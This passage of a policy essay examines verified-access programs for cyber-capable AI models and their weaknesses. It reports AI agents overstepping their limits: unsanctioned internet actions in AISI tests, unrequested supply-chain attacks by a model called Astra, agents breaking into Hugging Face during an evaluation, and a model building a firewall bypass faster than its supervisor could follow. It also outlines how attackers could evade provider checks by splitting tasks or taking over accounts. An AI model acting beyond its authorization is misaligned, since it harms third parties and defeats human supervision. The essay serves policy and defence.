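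Independent researchers fare worst, since neither company lets them apply for the tier that includes exploit development, however good their record is. Small firms can apply, but a consultant who works alone can't meet the requirement for two certified testers. She could still qualify if her firm has been publicly credited with finding a flaw. This is a sensible alternative because it rewards skill rather than size, though it favours people who look for new flaws over those who test hospitals for known ones.

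The US government takes part in reviews for the highest tier, so foreign defenders depend on its view of them even when they meet every written condition. This would apply, for example, to a power company in Lyon that wants to test its own grid. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, says that before October only some verified American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more organisations in the US and abroad.

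In August, many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Providers have since tried to widen access. OpenAI invites infrastructure operators, non-profits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised access, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces a pilot that adds training for state, local and tribal defenders. Such help matters as much as the admission rules to a rural hospital, which may have no staff with time to use the tool.

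### Attackers who get round the check

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". An attacker with an open-weight model does not need to apply for access. The checks are therefore most useful while open-weight models are less capable than hosted ones, and only for tasks where that difference matters.

A criminal can also take over the account of someone who has passed verification. Suppose 1,000 organisations fill all 75 of their Red Team places, and intruders take over one account in 10,000 each year. They would gain seven or eight accounts a year with almost no filters. Physical security keys make takeovers much harder, because a victim can't type one into a fake website. They help less if the intruder already controls the victim's computer.

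A list of restricted tasks has another gap, because an attacker can divide the work. Anthropic would often allow any user to look up an organisation's public servers, read about an old flaw or debug a short program. A provider may recognise the pattern if all the requests come from one account, but not if the attacker spreads them over three providers. The providers could share warnings about suspicious accounts, but a user whom one of them wrongly flagged might then lose access to all three. Restricting every harmless step would make the rule apply to the hospital programmer again.

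### Harm that no user requested

These checks all treat the user as the source of danger. Vetting customers would not have prevented the unsanctioned internet actions that AISI counted in its 2026 tests, where AI agents took 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent). With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 14 per cent. Vetting would also not have prevented Astra's unrequested supply-chain attacks, which occurred in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs with its classifiers off.

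Verified access may even increase this risk. A filter that blocks a criminal's request may also stop an attack that the model starts by itself, but the provider loosens that filter for the users it trusts most. Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5 under Red Team Access triggered no cyber blocks. Carroll's experience suggests that an expert may be able to supervise little of what a model does. He said that Claude built the technique for getting past the ticket company's firewall largely on its own, faster than he could understand it.

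Suppose the hospital's tester tells an agent to test one server, and the agent tampers with a supplier's software instead. She has a certificate and the hospital authorised the test, but the supplier did not authorise any of this. Criminal laws that require intent would probably not apply to her. Under OpenAI's contract for approved organisations, the customer must cover third-party claims, without the usual limit on liability, if someone uses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms. It is unclear whether an act that nobody requested counts as such a use. If it does, the testing firm would pay for behaviour that it could not have found by checking its own staff.

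Limiting what the agent can reach would help protect against attacks, whether a person or the model itself starts them. Anthropic already requires controls on outgoing network traffic in its two upper tiers. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping cybersecurity work away from sensitive live systems, monitoring the agent and defining which systems and actions are authorised. A statute could make these measures a condition of accreditation. It could also require the provider to test, before loosening the filters, how often a model acts outside its instructions, since only the provider can retrain the model.

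These duties would also have to cover the developers' own work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an OpenAI evaluation, so there was no customer to verify.
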